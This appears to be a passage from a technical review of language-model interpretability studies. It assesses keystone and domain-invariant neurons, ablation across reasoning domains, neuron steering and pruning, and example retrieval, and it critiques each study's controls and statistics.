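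Their method needs only four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a school arithmetic problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they average the magnitude of every neuron's activation over the tokens the model generates. They rank the neurons by this average within each layer and matrix type, keep the top fraction, and select the neurons on all four lists. They then zero a growing share of this ranked set to find how few removals make the model collapse.

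The DIN pruning test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the count was 90 neurons, or 0.0072 per cent of the total. The table compares removing them with other removals in the same model. Accuracies are percentages on MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500, MGSM (school maths in several languages) and EvalPlus (programming), and perplexity is measured on C4, a collection of web text.

| Neurons removed | C4 perplexity | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
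|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.78 | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 522 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 with the largest weights | 13.60 | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| 4,288 random | 12.32 | 69.8 | 40.4 | 66.6 | 49.7 |
| 8,576 random | 14.86 | 57.9 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| 71,936 random | 447 | 18.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 144,064 random | 7,910 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing an equal number of random neurons left accuracy close to normal. Bringing all four scores to zero required removing 144,064 random neurons, about 1,600 times as many. Ji and colleagues were looking for a set whose removal breaks the model, so the collapse itself is less surprising than how few neurons it took.

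MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25 per cent. A score of zero suggests that the model could no longer write a readable answer in the required form, in which case the test can't show whether any knowledge or reasoning is still intact.

The set also depends little on the prompts. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five different groups of prompts, the sets for this model had an average Jaccard overlap of 97 per cent, and the lowest figure for any model was 74 per cent. A search can therefore give highly repeatable results across several kinds of task even when the units it finds serve all of them.

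Ji and colleagues also conclude that pretraining largely fixes the set of keystone neurons, because the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models keep much of it through instruction tuning. In Gemma 3, however, tuning replaces many of the keystone neurons. But even in Llama the set can change considerably. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has 30 keystone neurons and the instruction-tuned version has 90, so at least 60 of the 90 are not in the base set. Ji and colleagues describe this as tuning "thickening" an existing backbone. Another possibility is that more neurons must be removed before the tuned model collapses, which would enlarge the set without any neuron changing its role.

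Keystone neurons respond differently from massive activations when their values are held constant. Replacing their values with an average over the generated text, or with the value at the first generated token, still reduced all four accuracies to zero. Ji and colleagues infer that these neurons carry information that changes from token to token.

That inference depends on which token positions the replacement covered. Replacing a spike with a single average over all tokens removes most of it. If a dimension is 2,557 at the first token and 0.2 at each of the other 99, its average is about 26, and putting 26 at the first token removes 99 per cent of the spike. Owen and colleagues avoided this by using separate averages for first tokens and later ones. If some keystone neurons help to create the first token's spike, and Ji and colleagues' replacement also covered that token, the collapse could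 have the same cause as in the zeroing test. Repeating the replacement test with a separate average for each position would show whether it does.

### Why a search for agreement would find them

A dimension with a massive activation passes easily if the selection rule compares dimensions within a layer. For example, the dimension that is 2,557 at the first token and 0.2 elsewhere averages about 26 on a 100-token maths problem and 13 on a 200-token logic puzzle. If the other averages in a layer of 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.3, its z-scores are about 51 and 36. It would rank first in both domains because of its value at a single token that comes before the problem.

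Other rules are less vulnerable. A test for a small gap between the domain means could reject this dimension, because its average halves when the text doubles in length. The simplest safeguard is to leave the first token out of the average, along with any other token where activations spike. Dimensions that are moderately large throughout a text would remain and could still pass as invariant.

Yan and colleagues' pruned set plausibly contained such a dimension, and their p-value at layer −6 was already a hint of a single influential one. If Llama-3.1-8B cancels its spikes as late as Llama 3 8B does, they are still present after layers −6 to −2, where Yan and colleagues report increases of 5.2 to 8.1 per cent. They are gone after layer −1, so the spike explanation predicts a much smaller effect there. Yan and colleagues report a significant effect in all six layers, and an increase of similar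 size at layer −1 would count against the spike explanation.

The size of the effect is also a problem for this explanation. Zeroing spikes in the smaller Llama-3.2 models raised perplexity by a factor of hundreds or thousands, compared with an increase of about 8 per cent here. But Owen and colleagues removed the spikes in an early layer, so almost the whole network ran without them, whereas only five layers remain after layer −6. Zeroing only the spike dimensions in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would show how much of the 8 per cent they can explain.

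### Separating general need from a reasoning role

A unit has a general role if the model needs it to process text of any kind, and a reasoning role if it contributes specifically to working out an answer. Comparing the damage on reasoning tasks with the damage on plain text does not reliably separate the two roles, because reasoning tasks are more fragile to begin with. Removing 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent, while its MMLU score went from 82.1 to 82.4. Since those neurons were chosen at random, the drop in maths accuracy is not evidence that they have a reasoning role.

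One likely reason for the larger drop in maths is that the answers are longer. If slight damage gives each generated token a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, the model will complete a 500-token solution without such an error about 61 per cent of the time, and a five-token answer more than 99 per cent of the time. A larger drop in maths may therefore reflect only the length of the answers.

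A better control is a random set that does the same damage to plain text, even if it contains many more units. Ji and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this comparison. Removing the 90 neurons with the largest weights harms maths about as much as the damage to ordinary text would predict, although they look like maths neurons because the MATH-500 score falls by 20 points and the MMLU score by under 4. Their removal raises C4 perplexity to 13.60, about halfway between the results for removing 4,288 and 8,576 random neurons. Interpolating between those two results gives an expected MATH-500 score of 31 per cent, compared with an actual score of 29.5.

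The test of the keystone neurons in this model is no stricter. Removing them gives a C4 perplexity of 522 and no correct answers, while removing the random set with a perplexity of 447 gives scores of zero on maths and programming and close to zero on MGSM. These results are consistent with the keystone neurons having a general role.

The Qwen3-8B result is harder to explain. Removing the model's 126 keystone neurons raised C4 perplexity only from 15.74 to 19.53, yet all four accuracies fell to zero, so plain-text perplexity clearly doesn't capture all the damage. Because the general-knowledge score also fell to zero, the lost function is more likely to be writing an answer than reasoning about it. A modest rise in perplexity, like the one in the DIN test, could therefore accompany either a trivial loss or a complete failure on tasks.

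Ji and colleagues matched their random controls for matrix type and separately tested neurons with large weights, but they did not match for activation size. Their method could also be used to select and remove neurons that are just as active as the keystone neurons, but only on one or two of the four prompts. If removing those did equal damage, activation size would explain the result and agreement across tasks would add nothing. If it did much less damage, agreement would be informative, though it could still point to general machinery.

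Researchers can identify outliers to exclude before selection by running the model on texts that have the same format as the problems but contain no problem to solve. They then drop every dimension that spikes on those texts or is large throughout. If left in, such dimensions can also dominate similarity scores in retrieval.

Units can also be selected by how much they change. A LessWrong discussion, *do we need sparsity afterall*, describes ranking neurons by the difference in activation between two nearly identical prompts, multiplied by the gradient, which is a form of attribution patching. A dimension that is 400 in both prompts has a difference of zero, so it scores zero even if the model would fail badly without it. The discussion's evidence is informal, but the zero score follows directly from the formula.

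### A unit that everything needs

Defenders of domain-invariant neurons can correctly reply that a unit needed for everything is still needed for reasoning, which supports the claim that a model depends on the same unit in maths and logic. Identifying such units would also be useful, since anyone compressing or editing the model should leave them alone. But a unit can be needed for reasoning without doing the reasoning, just as the final matrix that turns a hidden state into word probabilities is needed for arithmetic without doing the arithmetic.

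Some evidence suggests that general-purpose units can affect reasoning in particular. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) cites work in which amplifying selected high-impact activations encouraged a model to reason step by step, without further training. When Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on maths examples, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 29.3 to 50.3 per cent. Training all parameters raised it to 45.0 per cent.

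Training these neurons was an effective way to adjust the model, but the benefit was not specific to maths. The model's MMLU score also rose from 41.1 to 44.8, and training the same neurons on a safety task improved that task too. Training critical units does not always help, however. When Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 super-weight positions in the small OLMo-1B model, its accuracy on the science test fell from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent. Training the same number of random positions in the same matrices raised accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent.

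Models may also need massive activations because of their architecture rather than the tasks they perform. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that arranging normalisation differently can suppress these spikes without making the model worse at predicting text. So even if a Llama model fails at both maths and logic without its spikes, a model built differently could learn both without ever having them.

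## Ablation across different kinds of reasoning

Removing the units a language model needs for arithmetic would harm only its arithmetic if it used separate units for each kind of reasoning. If it used the same units for all reasoning, it would also get worse at syllogisms and at guessing how a friend feels. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of task can distinguish these possibilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this for 46 tasks and six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Tasks of the same kind shared many of their most important MLP neurons, while tasks of different kinds shared few.

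### Four domains and 46 tasks

The domains come from neuroscience, because human brains have largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, and reasoning about physical objects and other people's minds. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether models trained to predict text have a similar division. They used 8 language tasks, 20 formal tasks (9 in arithmetic, 4 in logic and 7 in code and algorithms), 9 physical tasks and 9 social tasks. Neuroscientists have not tested many of these exact tasks on people, so the assignment of some tasks to domains is a hypothesis.

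Each task consists of minimal pairs, in which two versions of a problem differ in one detail and have different answers. One arithmetic pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". One social pair is about how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. Both versions have the same number of tokens. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly, and left out any task where it did so for fewer than 60 per cent of pairs.

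### Attribution patching on one pair

One could find the neurons that matter for addition by running the model on "86 + 15 =", replacing one neuron's value with its value on "86 + 16 =", and measuring how far the answer moves from 101 towards 102. Doing this for every neuron takes a lot of compute, since Llama-3.1-70B, one of the six models, has about 2.3 million MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, using one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients.

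Let $L$ be the model's score for "101" minus its score for "102". The attribution of neuron $i$ is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's value on each version and the gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes with that value. Suppose a neuron has the value 1.4 on the original and 0.6 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.5. Its attribution is 0.4, so swapping in the alternative value should cut the lead of "101" by about 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it has no influence on $L$, or if its value is the same on both versions.

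Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token of the prompt and summed them over all the pairs in a task. They selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest positive totals. The formula assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its value, so it can be wrong for neurons whose effect levels off. Han and colleagues therefore also tested the selected neurons by ablation.

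### How much the domains share

Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. In Mistral-Small-24B, the smallest of the six models, each task's list has 1,311 neurons. Its average overlap was 11.1 per cent within a domain, or roughly 260 shared neurons, and 3.2 per cent across domains, or roughly 80. Two random lists would share one or two neurons, so the overlap across domains is small but still about 60 times what chance would produce.

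In the ablation test, Han and colleagues selected neurons using one task and ablated them on problems from another. For example, they took the neurons selected for addition, ran the model on a syllogism, and replaced those neurons' values with their values on the other version of the same syllogism. Across all combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains. The table breaks this down by domain.

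| Domain of the ablated neurons | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall figure of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which makes up 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Giving each domain equal weight lowers it to 19.1 points, compared with 2.4 outside the domain. The gap for social reasoning is not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but the general pattern appears in each of the six models.

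The separation also depends on how many neurons one selects. The next table shows overlaps averaged over the six models and accuracy losses in Qwen2.5-32B, with the domains weighted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected for random lists | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
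| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With 5 per cent of neurons selected, the overlaps within and across domains are similar, and ablating one domain's neurons lowers scores in the others by 16.6 points. Yan and colleagues selected 3 to 10 per cent of units when looking for DINs. Selections that broad would probably include many units that matter to several kinds of task, even in a model whose most important neurons are specialised.

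Han and colleagues compare each domain's neurons with those of other domains but not with random neurons. Comparing across domains is enough to show specialisation, but it doesn't establish what causes the small cross-domain losses, because ablating random neurons might also have lowered scores by a point or two.

### Checks on the result

The size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement value. In Qwen2.5-32B, giving formal-reasoning neurons their values from the alternative problem lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting them to their mean lowered scores by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero by 6.2. Values from the alternative problem remove the information about the right answer and also support the wrong one, so most of the 32.9-point drop comes from pushing the model toward the wrong answer. The 8.0-point drop is a better estimate of how much the model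 depends on the neurons. The neurons still look specialised under mean ablation, which lowered scores outside formal reasoning by only 0.6 points.

The method might find four groups in any model simply because the tasks use different vocabulary. To test this, Han and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77 per cent of language pairs, but only 3 per cent of formal, 5 per cent of physical and 9 per cent of social ones. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but GPT-2 scored lower on the reasoning pairs because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its neurons overlapped 2.67 times as much within domains as across them, and the ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks. In the six large models, the ratio was between 3.5 and 5.9.

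This check is weaker than it looks because attribution patching has little to measure when a model gives nearly the same output for both versions of a prompt. Its rankings will then be noisy, whatever information about physics or emotions the model encodes. GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models. A large model that parses the prompts correctly but fails the tasks would be a better comparison.

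Han and colleagues also tested the vocabulary explanation directly. They clustered the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap and compared the groups with the intended domains. Agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clustering the tasks by the wording or meaning of their prompts gave at most 0.39, using SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after a regression controlled for SBERT similarity, but the domain effect was only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when controlling for three cruder measures. Similar meaning probably explains some but not all of the overlap.

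Prompt format may explain some of the rest. Seven of the nine physical tasks use a template with two solved examples followed by a new case, as do three of the social tasks. A neuron that matches the new case to one of the examples and copies its label would score highly on all ten tasks without contributing anything specific to physics or emotions. This could also explain why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7 per cent.

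Free-form answers also illustrate the effects of ablation, though only anecdotally. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days differs from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the 5 per cent of neurons selected for language, the model got the physics right but wrote faulty English. When they instead zeroed 5 per cent selected for physical reasoning, its English was fluent but its conclusions were wrong.

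### Where maths and logic fall

This study puts arithmetic and logic in the same domain, so its results are consistent with the two sharing units, but the averages for formal reasoning don't establish that they do. Only 72 of the 380 combinations of formal tasks pair arithmetic with logic. If ablation lowered scores by just 3 points in those 72, about as much as for tasks outside the domain, an average loss of 38.8 points in the others would still produce the overall average of 32.0, and a loss of that size is quite possible. The clustering is somewhat better evidence because it groups most tasks with the rest of their domain, although logic tasks could have joined the formal group through their overlap with code.

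The logic pairs are also poorly suited to finding neurons that carry out deductions. In three of the four logic tasks, both versions have the same premises and differ only in whether the question asks for the right or the wrong conclusion. A neuron that encodes which conclusion follows has the same value in both, so it scores zero. High-scoring neurons are more likely to handle the words "right" and "wrong" or the choice of answer. Pairs that change a premise, as in the altered item about Fae the cat, would avoid this problem. The arithmetic pairs already do, because changing a number changes the calculation.

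Units that serve every kind of reasoning look rare in this study, but attribution patching would miss massive activations, along with any keystone neurons whose values are the same in both versions of a pair. A model can therefore have specialised neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning while relying on a few general-purpose units for both, so Han and colleagues' results don't conflict with the collapse that Ji and colleagues caused by removing 90 neurons. Specialised MLP neurons also don't rule out shared residual dimensions like the DINs, because neurons with different functions can add to the same dimension.

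Han and colleagues also studied answers that the model gives without writing out any steps. A GSM8K solution takes several sentences, and much of the computation happens while the model writes them. Neurons involved in choosing or checking the next step might be more general than those involved in finishing a single sum, but finding them requires analyzing whole solutions.

### Neurons that separate correct from incorrect solutions

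Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, do look at whole solutions. Their method, AdaRAS, starts from a model's own attempts at a problem. They sample several solutions, pair correct ones with incorrect ones, and average each MLP neuron's value over all the tokens in a solution. A neuron's score is its mean over correct solutions minus its mean over incorrect ones:

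$$S_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{correct}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{incorrect}}$$

The selection rule keeps only neurons whose two means have opposite signs, then takes the 50 with the largest scores in either direction. These make up about 0.03 per cent of all MLP neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, the study's main model. A neuron with means of 0.3 and −0.2 passes, while one with means of 12.5 and 11.5 fails, although the difference between its means is twice as large. The rule therefore excludes neurons that are always strongly active in one direction. It is almost the reverse of the DIN rule, which requires matching signs in two domains.

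AdaRAS then strengthens the pattern associated with correct solutions instead of removing neurons. At every token the model generates, AdaRAS adds $\alpha S_i$ to each selected neuron, where $\alpha$ is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. It steers the model only when a separate classifier predicts from the prompt that the model is likely to fail.

The most striking results come from AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. AdaRAS raised accuracy from 47.8 to 60.9 per cent on the 2024 problems and from 40.9 to 54.5 per cent on the 2025 problems, while steering random neurons lowered it to 34.8 and 27.3 per cent. These test sets contain only 23 and 22 problems, so AdaRAS solved three more in each and random steering solved three fewer. Without the opposite-sign condition, AdaRAS solved two fewer problems in each set than with it. Differences this small could easily be due to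 chance, especially after a search for the best steering strength.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of AdaRAS more reliably on a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. When the model always picked the most likely next token, AdaRAS raised its accuracy by 9 points on AIME 2024 and 14 points on AIME 2025. When the model sampled tokens with the developer's recommended settings, the average gain over four runs was about 1 point on each set, less than the variation between runs. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from correcting a weakness of always picking the most likely token, such as getting stuck in a loop.

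Transfer from maths to code bears most directly on whether different kinds of reasoning share units. Dong and colleagues selected neurons on AIME, then steered them on other tests, including two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Test set | Problems | No steering | Neurons selected on similar problems | Neurons selected on AIME |
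|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 1,319 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 500 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 149 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 378 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 72.8 |

The maths neurons worked at least as well on code as neurons selected on code. On MBPP they helped the model solve 15 more problems, which is modest but harder to dismiss than a gain of three. They beat the code neurons by only two problems on each code set, which is too little to support the stronger claim that harder problems reveal more general neurons.

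Dong and colleagues conclude that the neurons capture reasoning mechanisms independent of the task. The results are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with the neurons helping the model stay on track in any long text. AdaRAS had no consistent effect on answer length, which counts against the simplest version of this second explanation. Researchers could test it further by steering the same neurons while the model writes a long text with no problem to solve, such as a summary, and checking whether the quality improves too. It would also help to steer random neurons on the code sets, since the random control covers the AIME problems but not code.

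Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar contrast in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*. They compare feed-forward neurons across reasoning chains of varying quality, then stimulate the ones that distinguish good chains from poor ones. They report that this guides the model towards better chains, though Dong and colleagues describe the gains as limited. In both studies, improvement under stimulation shows that the neurons can influence reasoning, but showing that the model needs them would take an ablation test.

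### Neurons shared by text and vision models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compare pairs of models instead of domains. Each pair has one model that handles only text and one that also handles images. They use GSM8K problems for the text model and geometry problems with diagrams for the vision-language model, each followed by the model's own solution. Like Ji and colleagues, they define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix. They select a neuron if zeroing it changes its layer's output by more than a set amount on every problem, and call it shared if they select it in both models.

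Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B shared 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons selected in either model, or 74.5 per cent. Three other pairs of models shared between 68 and 72 per cent. Most of the shared neurons were in the attention-key matrices, which help determine how much attention each token receives.

Common ancestry explains much of this overlap. Position 500 in a weight matrix means the same thing in two models only if both started from the same trained weights, and paired models such as the two Qwen2.5 models share a language backbone. Cui and colleagues describe one pair with a 48.0 per cent overlap as having different backbones, but they list Llama 3 as the basis of both. The overlap shows that later training left many important neurons in place, not that two models developed the same solution independently.

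Zeroing the shared neurons reduced every score to zero in all three vision-language models tested. The table compares this with zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers and matrices of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | Unchanged | Shared neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (maths with images) | 48.8 | 0 | 36.4 |
| ScienceQA (multiple-choice science) | 54.5 | 0 | 45.6 |
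| POPE (yes-or-no questions about objects in images) | 86.2 | 0 | 75.9 |
| MME (mainly perception; not a percentage) | 1,681 | 0 | 1,510 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the neurons are necessary for multi-step inference and specific to it. The evidence supports necessity, but the model also failed at recognising objects, which contradicts specificity. As with the keystone neurons, scores of zero even on multiple-choice questions suggest that the model could no longer produce a usable answer. The selection rule makes this likely because it picks neurons with a large effect on every input, without comparing against inputs that require no reasoning.

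To find out what individual neurons do, Cui and colleagues multiplied their values and recorded which tokens the model then generated most often. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each neuron's ten most frequent tokens were mathematical, and classed 80.4 per cent of the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as related to maths. However, a model solving maths problems will produce many mathematical tokens whichever neuron is amplified, so the percentage means little without the same figure for random neurons. Some of the example neurons also look more related to formatting than to maths, such as those that favour brackets or the ends of sentences.

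The shared neurons may still be useful for improving a model. Cui and colleagues moved part of the text model's weights into the vision-language model at only those neurons. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista score rose from 48.8 to 53.3, and its MME score from 1,681 to 1,713. They did not try the same transfer at an equal number of other neurons, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons contributed.

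### Neurons whose removal helps

Pruning influential neurons can also make a model more accurate. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, look for neurons behind shortcuts, such as linking a keyword to an answer option, that worked on some of the training data but mislead the model on a new task. They measure a neuron's influence with integrated gradients. This method scales the neuron's weight from zero to its actual value and averages the gradient of the model's top answer score along the way, then multiplies the average by the weight:

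$$\text{IG}_j = w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha w_j)}{\partial w_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $M$ is the score of the model's top-scoring answer, right or wrong. Averaging gradients along the path captures effects that level off, which a single gradient can miss. If a neuron raises $M$ by 2 points as its weight grows from zero to half its value and has no effect after that, the gradient at the full weight is zero, but the integral is still 2.

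Ali and colleagues average these scores over about ten examples. They then try pruning the top 5 to 40 per cent of neurons in one layer at a time, and keep the layer and percentage that give the best accuracy on a small validation set. They need labels to choose the layer and percentage, but not to rank the neurons.

Pruning the selected neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat raised accuracy on MMLU from 44.9 to 49.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and by 4.9 points on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but by only 0.7 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Random pruning generally brought no improvement. The search covers 256 combinations of layer and pruning percentage for a 32-layer model, so the comparison isolates the effect of neuron choice only if random pruning gets the same search.

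The gains show that a neuron can strongly influence a model's answers and still make them worse. They don't directly show that the pruned neurons are specific to one dataset. That would require finding another dataset on which pruning the same neurons lowers accuracy. Han and colleagues' approach of ablating one task's neurons while testing another would work well for this.

The result also shows that the search for DINs can't separate shared reasoning from a shared shortcut. A shortcut such as favouring the first answer option could be active in both maths and logic, and would then look consistent across domains. Pruning it might make the model's answers more accurate but still raise perplexity, if the shortcut had made the model confident in its predictions, so distinguishing the shortcut from reasoning requires an accuracy test.

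### The studies side by side

The table compares each study's main result with the DIN pruning test. Of the five, only the DIN test removes residual dimensions and measures perplexity instead of task performance.

| Study | Selection method | Unit | Control | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Attribution patching on minimal pairs | Top 0.1% of MLP neurons | Neurons selected for other domains | Accuracy after swapping in values from the alternative problem | −25.9 points within the domain; −2.5 outside it |
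| Dong and colleagues | Difference between correct and incorrect solutions, with opposite signs | 50 MLP neurons | Steering random neurons | Problems solved on AIME 2024, out of 23 | From 11 to 14; random steering: 8 |
| Cui and colleagues | Large effect on the layer's output in both models | Rows and columns of weight matrices | Equally many random neurons from the same layers and matrices | ScienceQA score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | From 54.5 to 0; random removal: 45.6 |
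| Ali and colleagues | Integrated gradients on the preferred answer | 5–40% of the neurons in one feed-forward block | Random pruning | MMLU accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat | From 44.9% to 49.7%; random pruning: generally no gain |
| Yan and colleagues | Matching polarity in two domains | Residual dimensions in one layer | 300 random sets of equal size | Perplexity after pruning layer −6 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +7.99%; random average: +0.07% |

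## Using the selected neurons to retrieve examples

Yan and colleagues use domain-invariant neurons to choose the worked examples in a prompt. Their method, DIN-Retrieval, compares a question with solved problems from another domain, using only the selected residual dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B answered FOLIO questions more accurately with two maths problems chosen this way than with no examples. However, choosing the problems with random dimensions produced more than half of that gain.

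### From neurons to a prompt

For each input, DIN-Retrieval keeps the values of the selected dimensions in several layers and joins them into one vector. With the best settings (a selection ratio of 0.03 in roughly the last four layers), Llama-3.1-8B would have 122 values per layer and a vector of about 490 numbers, out of some 16,400 in those layers. The method then computes the cosine similarity between the vector $v_q$ of the target question and the vector $v_e$ of each source example:

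$$\text{sim}(q,e) = \frac{v_q \cdot v_e}{\lVert v_q\rVert\,\lVert v_e\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

The two most similar examples might be nearly identical, so the method also penalises redundancy. In the standard form of this trade-off, called maximal marginal relevance, the next example is

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \notin S}\left[\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,e) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(e,s)\right],$$

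where $S$ contains the examples chosen so far and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity to the question counts. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the first choice is example A. Example B has a similarity of 0.88 to the question and 0.95 to A, so it scores 0.33. Example C has a similarity of only 0.80 to the question, but 0.50 to A, so it scores 0.41 and takes the second place.

The prompt consists of an instruction, the two source problems with their solutions, and the target question. The method needs questions from the target domain because the selection rule compares activations in both domains, but it doesn't need their answers. *Toward Robust In-Context Learning* (2026) covers the harder case where the target domain is inaccessible. Its retrieval framework, DOPA, uses other out-of-distribution data as a stand-in for the target.

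### A maths problem for a logic question

One of Yan and colleagues' cases is a FOLIO question about the video game The Legend of Zelda. Its premises are that any game selling more than a million copies will be on the Top 10 list, that Zelda sold more than a million, that a Japanese company made Zelda, and that Japanese companies made all the games on the list. The model has to judge the statement "The Legend of Zelda is not on the Top 10 list", which is false.

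Without examples, the model inferred that Zelda should be on the list. It then treated the statement as another given fact, found a contradiction, and answered "true".

DIN-Retrieval supplied a GSM8K problem about 25 years of Scrabble champions, one per year. Sixty per cent were women, and 40 per cent of the men had beards. In the solution, 40 per cent of the champions, or 10, were men, and 4 of those men had beards. With this example in the prompt, the model concluded that Zelda must be on the list and correctly answered "false".

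Yan and colleagues attribute such repairs to a match in reasoning structure. But the Zelda question needs only one application of a rule, and the original mistake was treating the statement under test as a premise. The Scrabble problem contains no statement to test. Both texts are about successful games, so retrieval may have matched their topic instead.

Yan and colleagues' second case is also consistent with retrieval by topic. The question is about Bonnie, a member of a club whose members take part in school events, and the retrieved maths problem asks what percentage of students are present in school. With the example, the model gave an answer that they count as a correction, but its argument is invalid. It derived that Bonnie is not a student if she chaperones dances and that she is a student if she does not. It treated these results as a contradiction, although they rest on opposite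 assumptions.

From this the model concluded that Bonnie neither chaperones dances nor performs in talent shows. The premises imply that she does at least one of these, because every member either performs or is inactive, and all inactive members chaperone dances. Yan and colleagues say retrieval helps a model keep conflicting cases apart, but this answer merges two of them. A retrieved example can evidently change the model's final label without making its reasoning sound.

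### Results in four directions

Yan and colleagues tested nine models, using maths examples for logic problems and logic examples for maths problems. The table shows percentage accuracy with DIN-Retrieval, and its arrows point from the source dataset to the target. The last two columns compare the mean of each row with the published average.

| Model | FOLIO → GSM8K | GSM8K → FOLIO | GSM8K → PrOntoQA | PrOntoQA → GSM8K | Mean of row | Printed average |
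|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 63.5 | 96.8 | 90.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.4 | 70.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.1 | 71.4 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 97.0 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.0 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.7 | 65.5 | 99.0 | 92.7 | 87.7 | 86.1 |
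| Gemma-3-27B | 95.1 | 68.9 | 99.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5 | 63.3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.7 |

The largest gains over zero-shot prompting, in which the model sees no examples, were on FOLIO, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 56.3 to 63.3 per cent. Many of the other changes were close to zero, and Yan and colleagues call the gains modest.

FOLIO also leaves the most room for improvement. Apart from Llama, every model scored at least 89.7 per cent on GSM8K and 93.9 per cent on PrOntoQA, and two answered every PrOntoQA question correctly. The pattern of gains is therefore only weak evidence that maths has more in common with FOLIO than with PrOntoQA.

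### Errors in the tables

Five of the nine printed averages are 0.2 to 1.7 points too low, more than rounding can explain. The zero-shot averages contain the same kind of error. For Qwen2.5-14B, the four zero-shot scores average 86.7, but the printed figure is 84.2. This model's gain from DIN-Retrieval is 2.0 points when calculated from the printed averages, but 1.2 when calculated from the individual scores.

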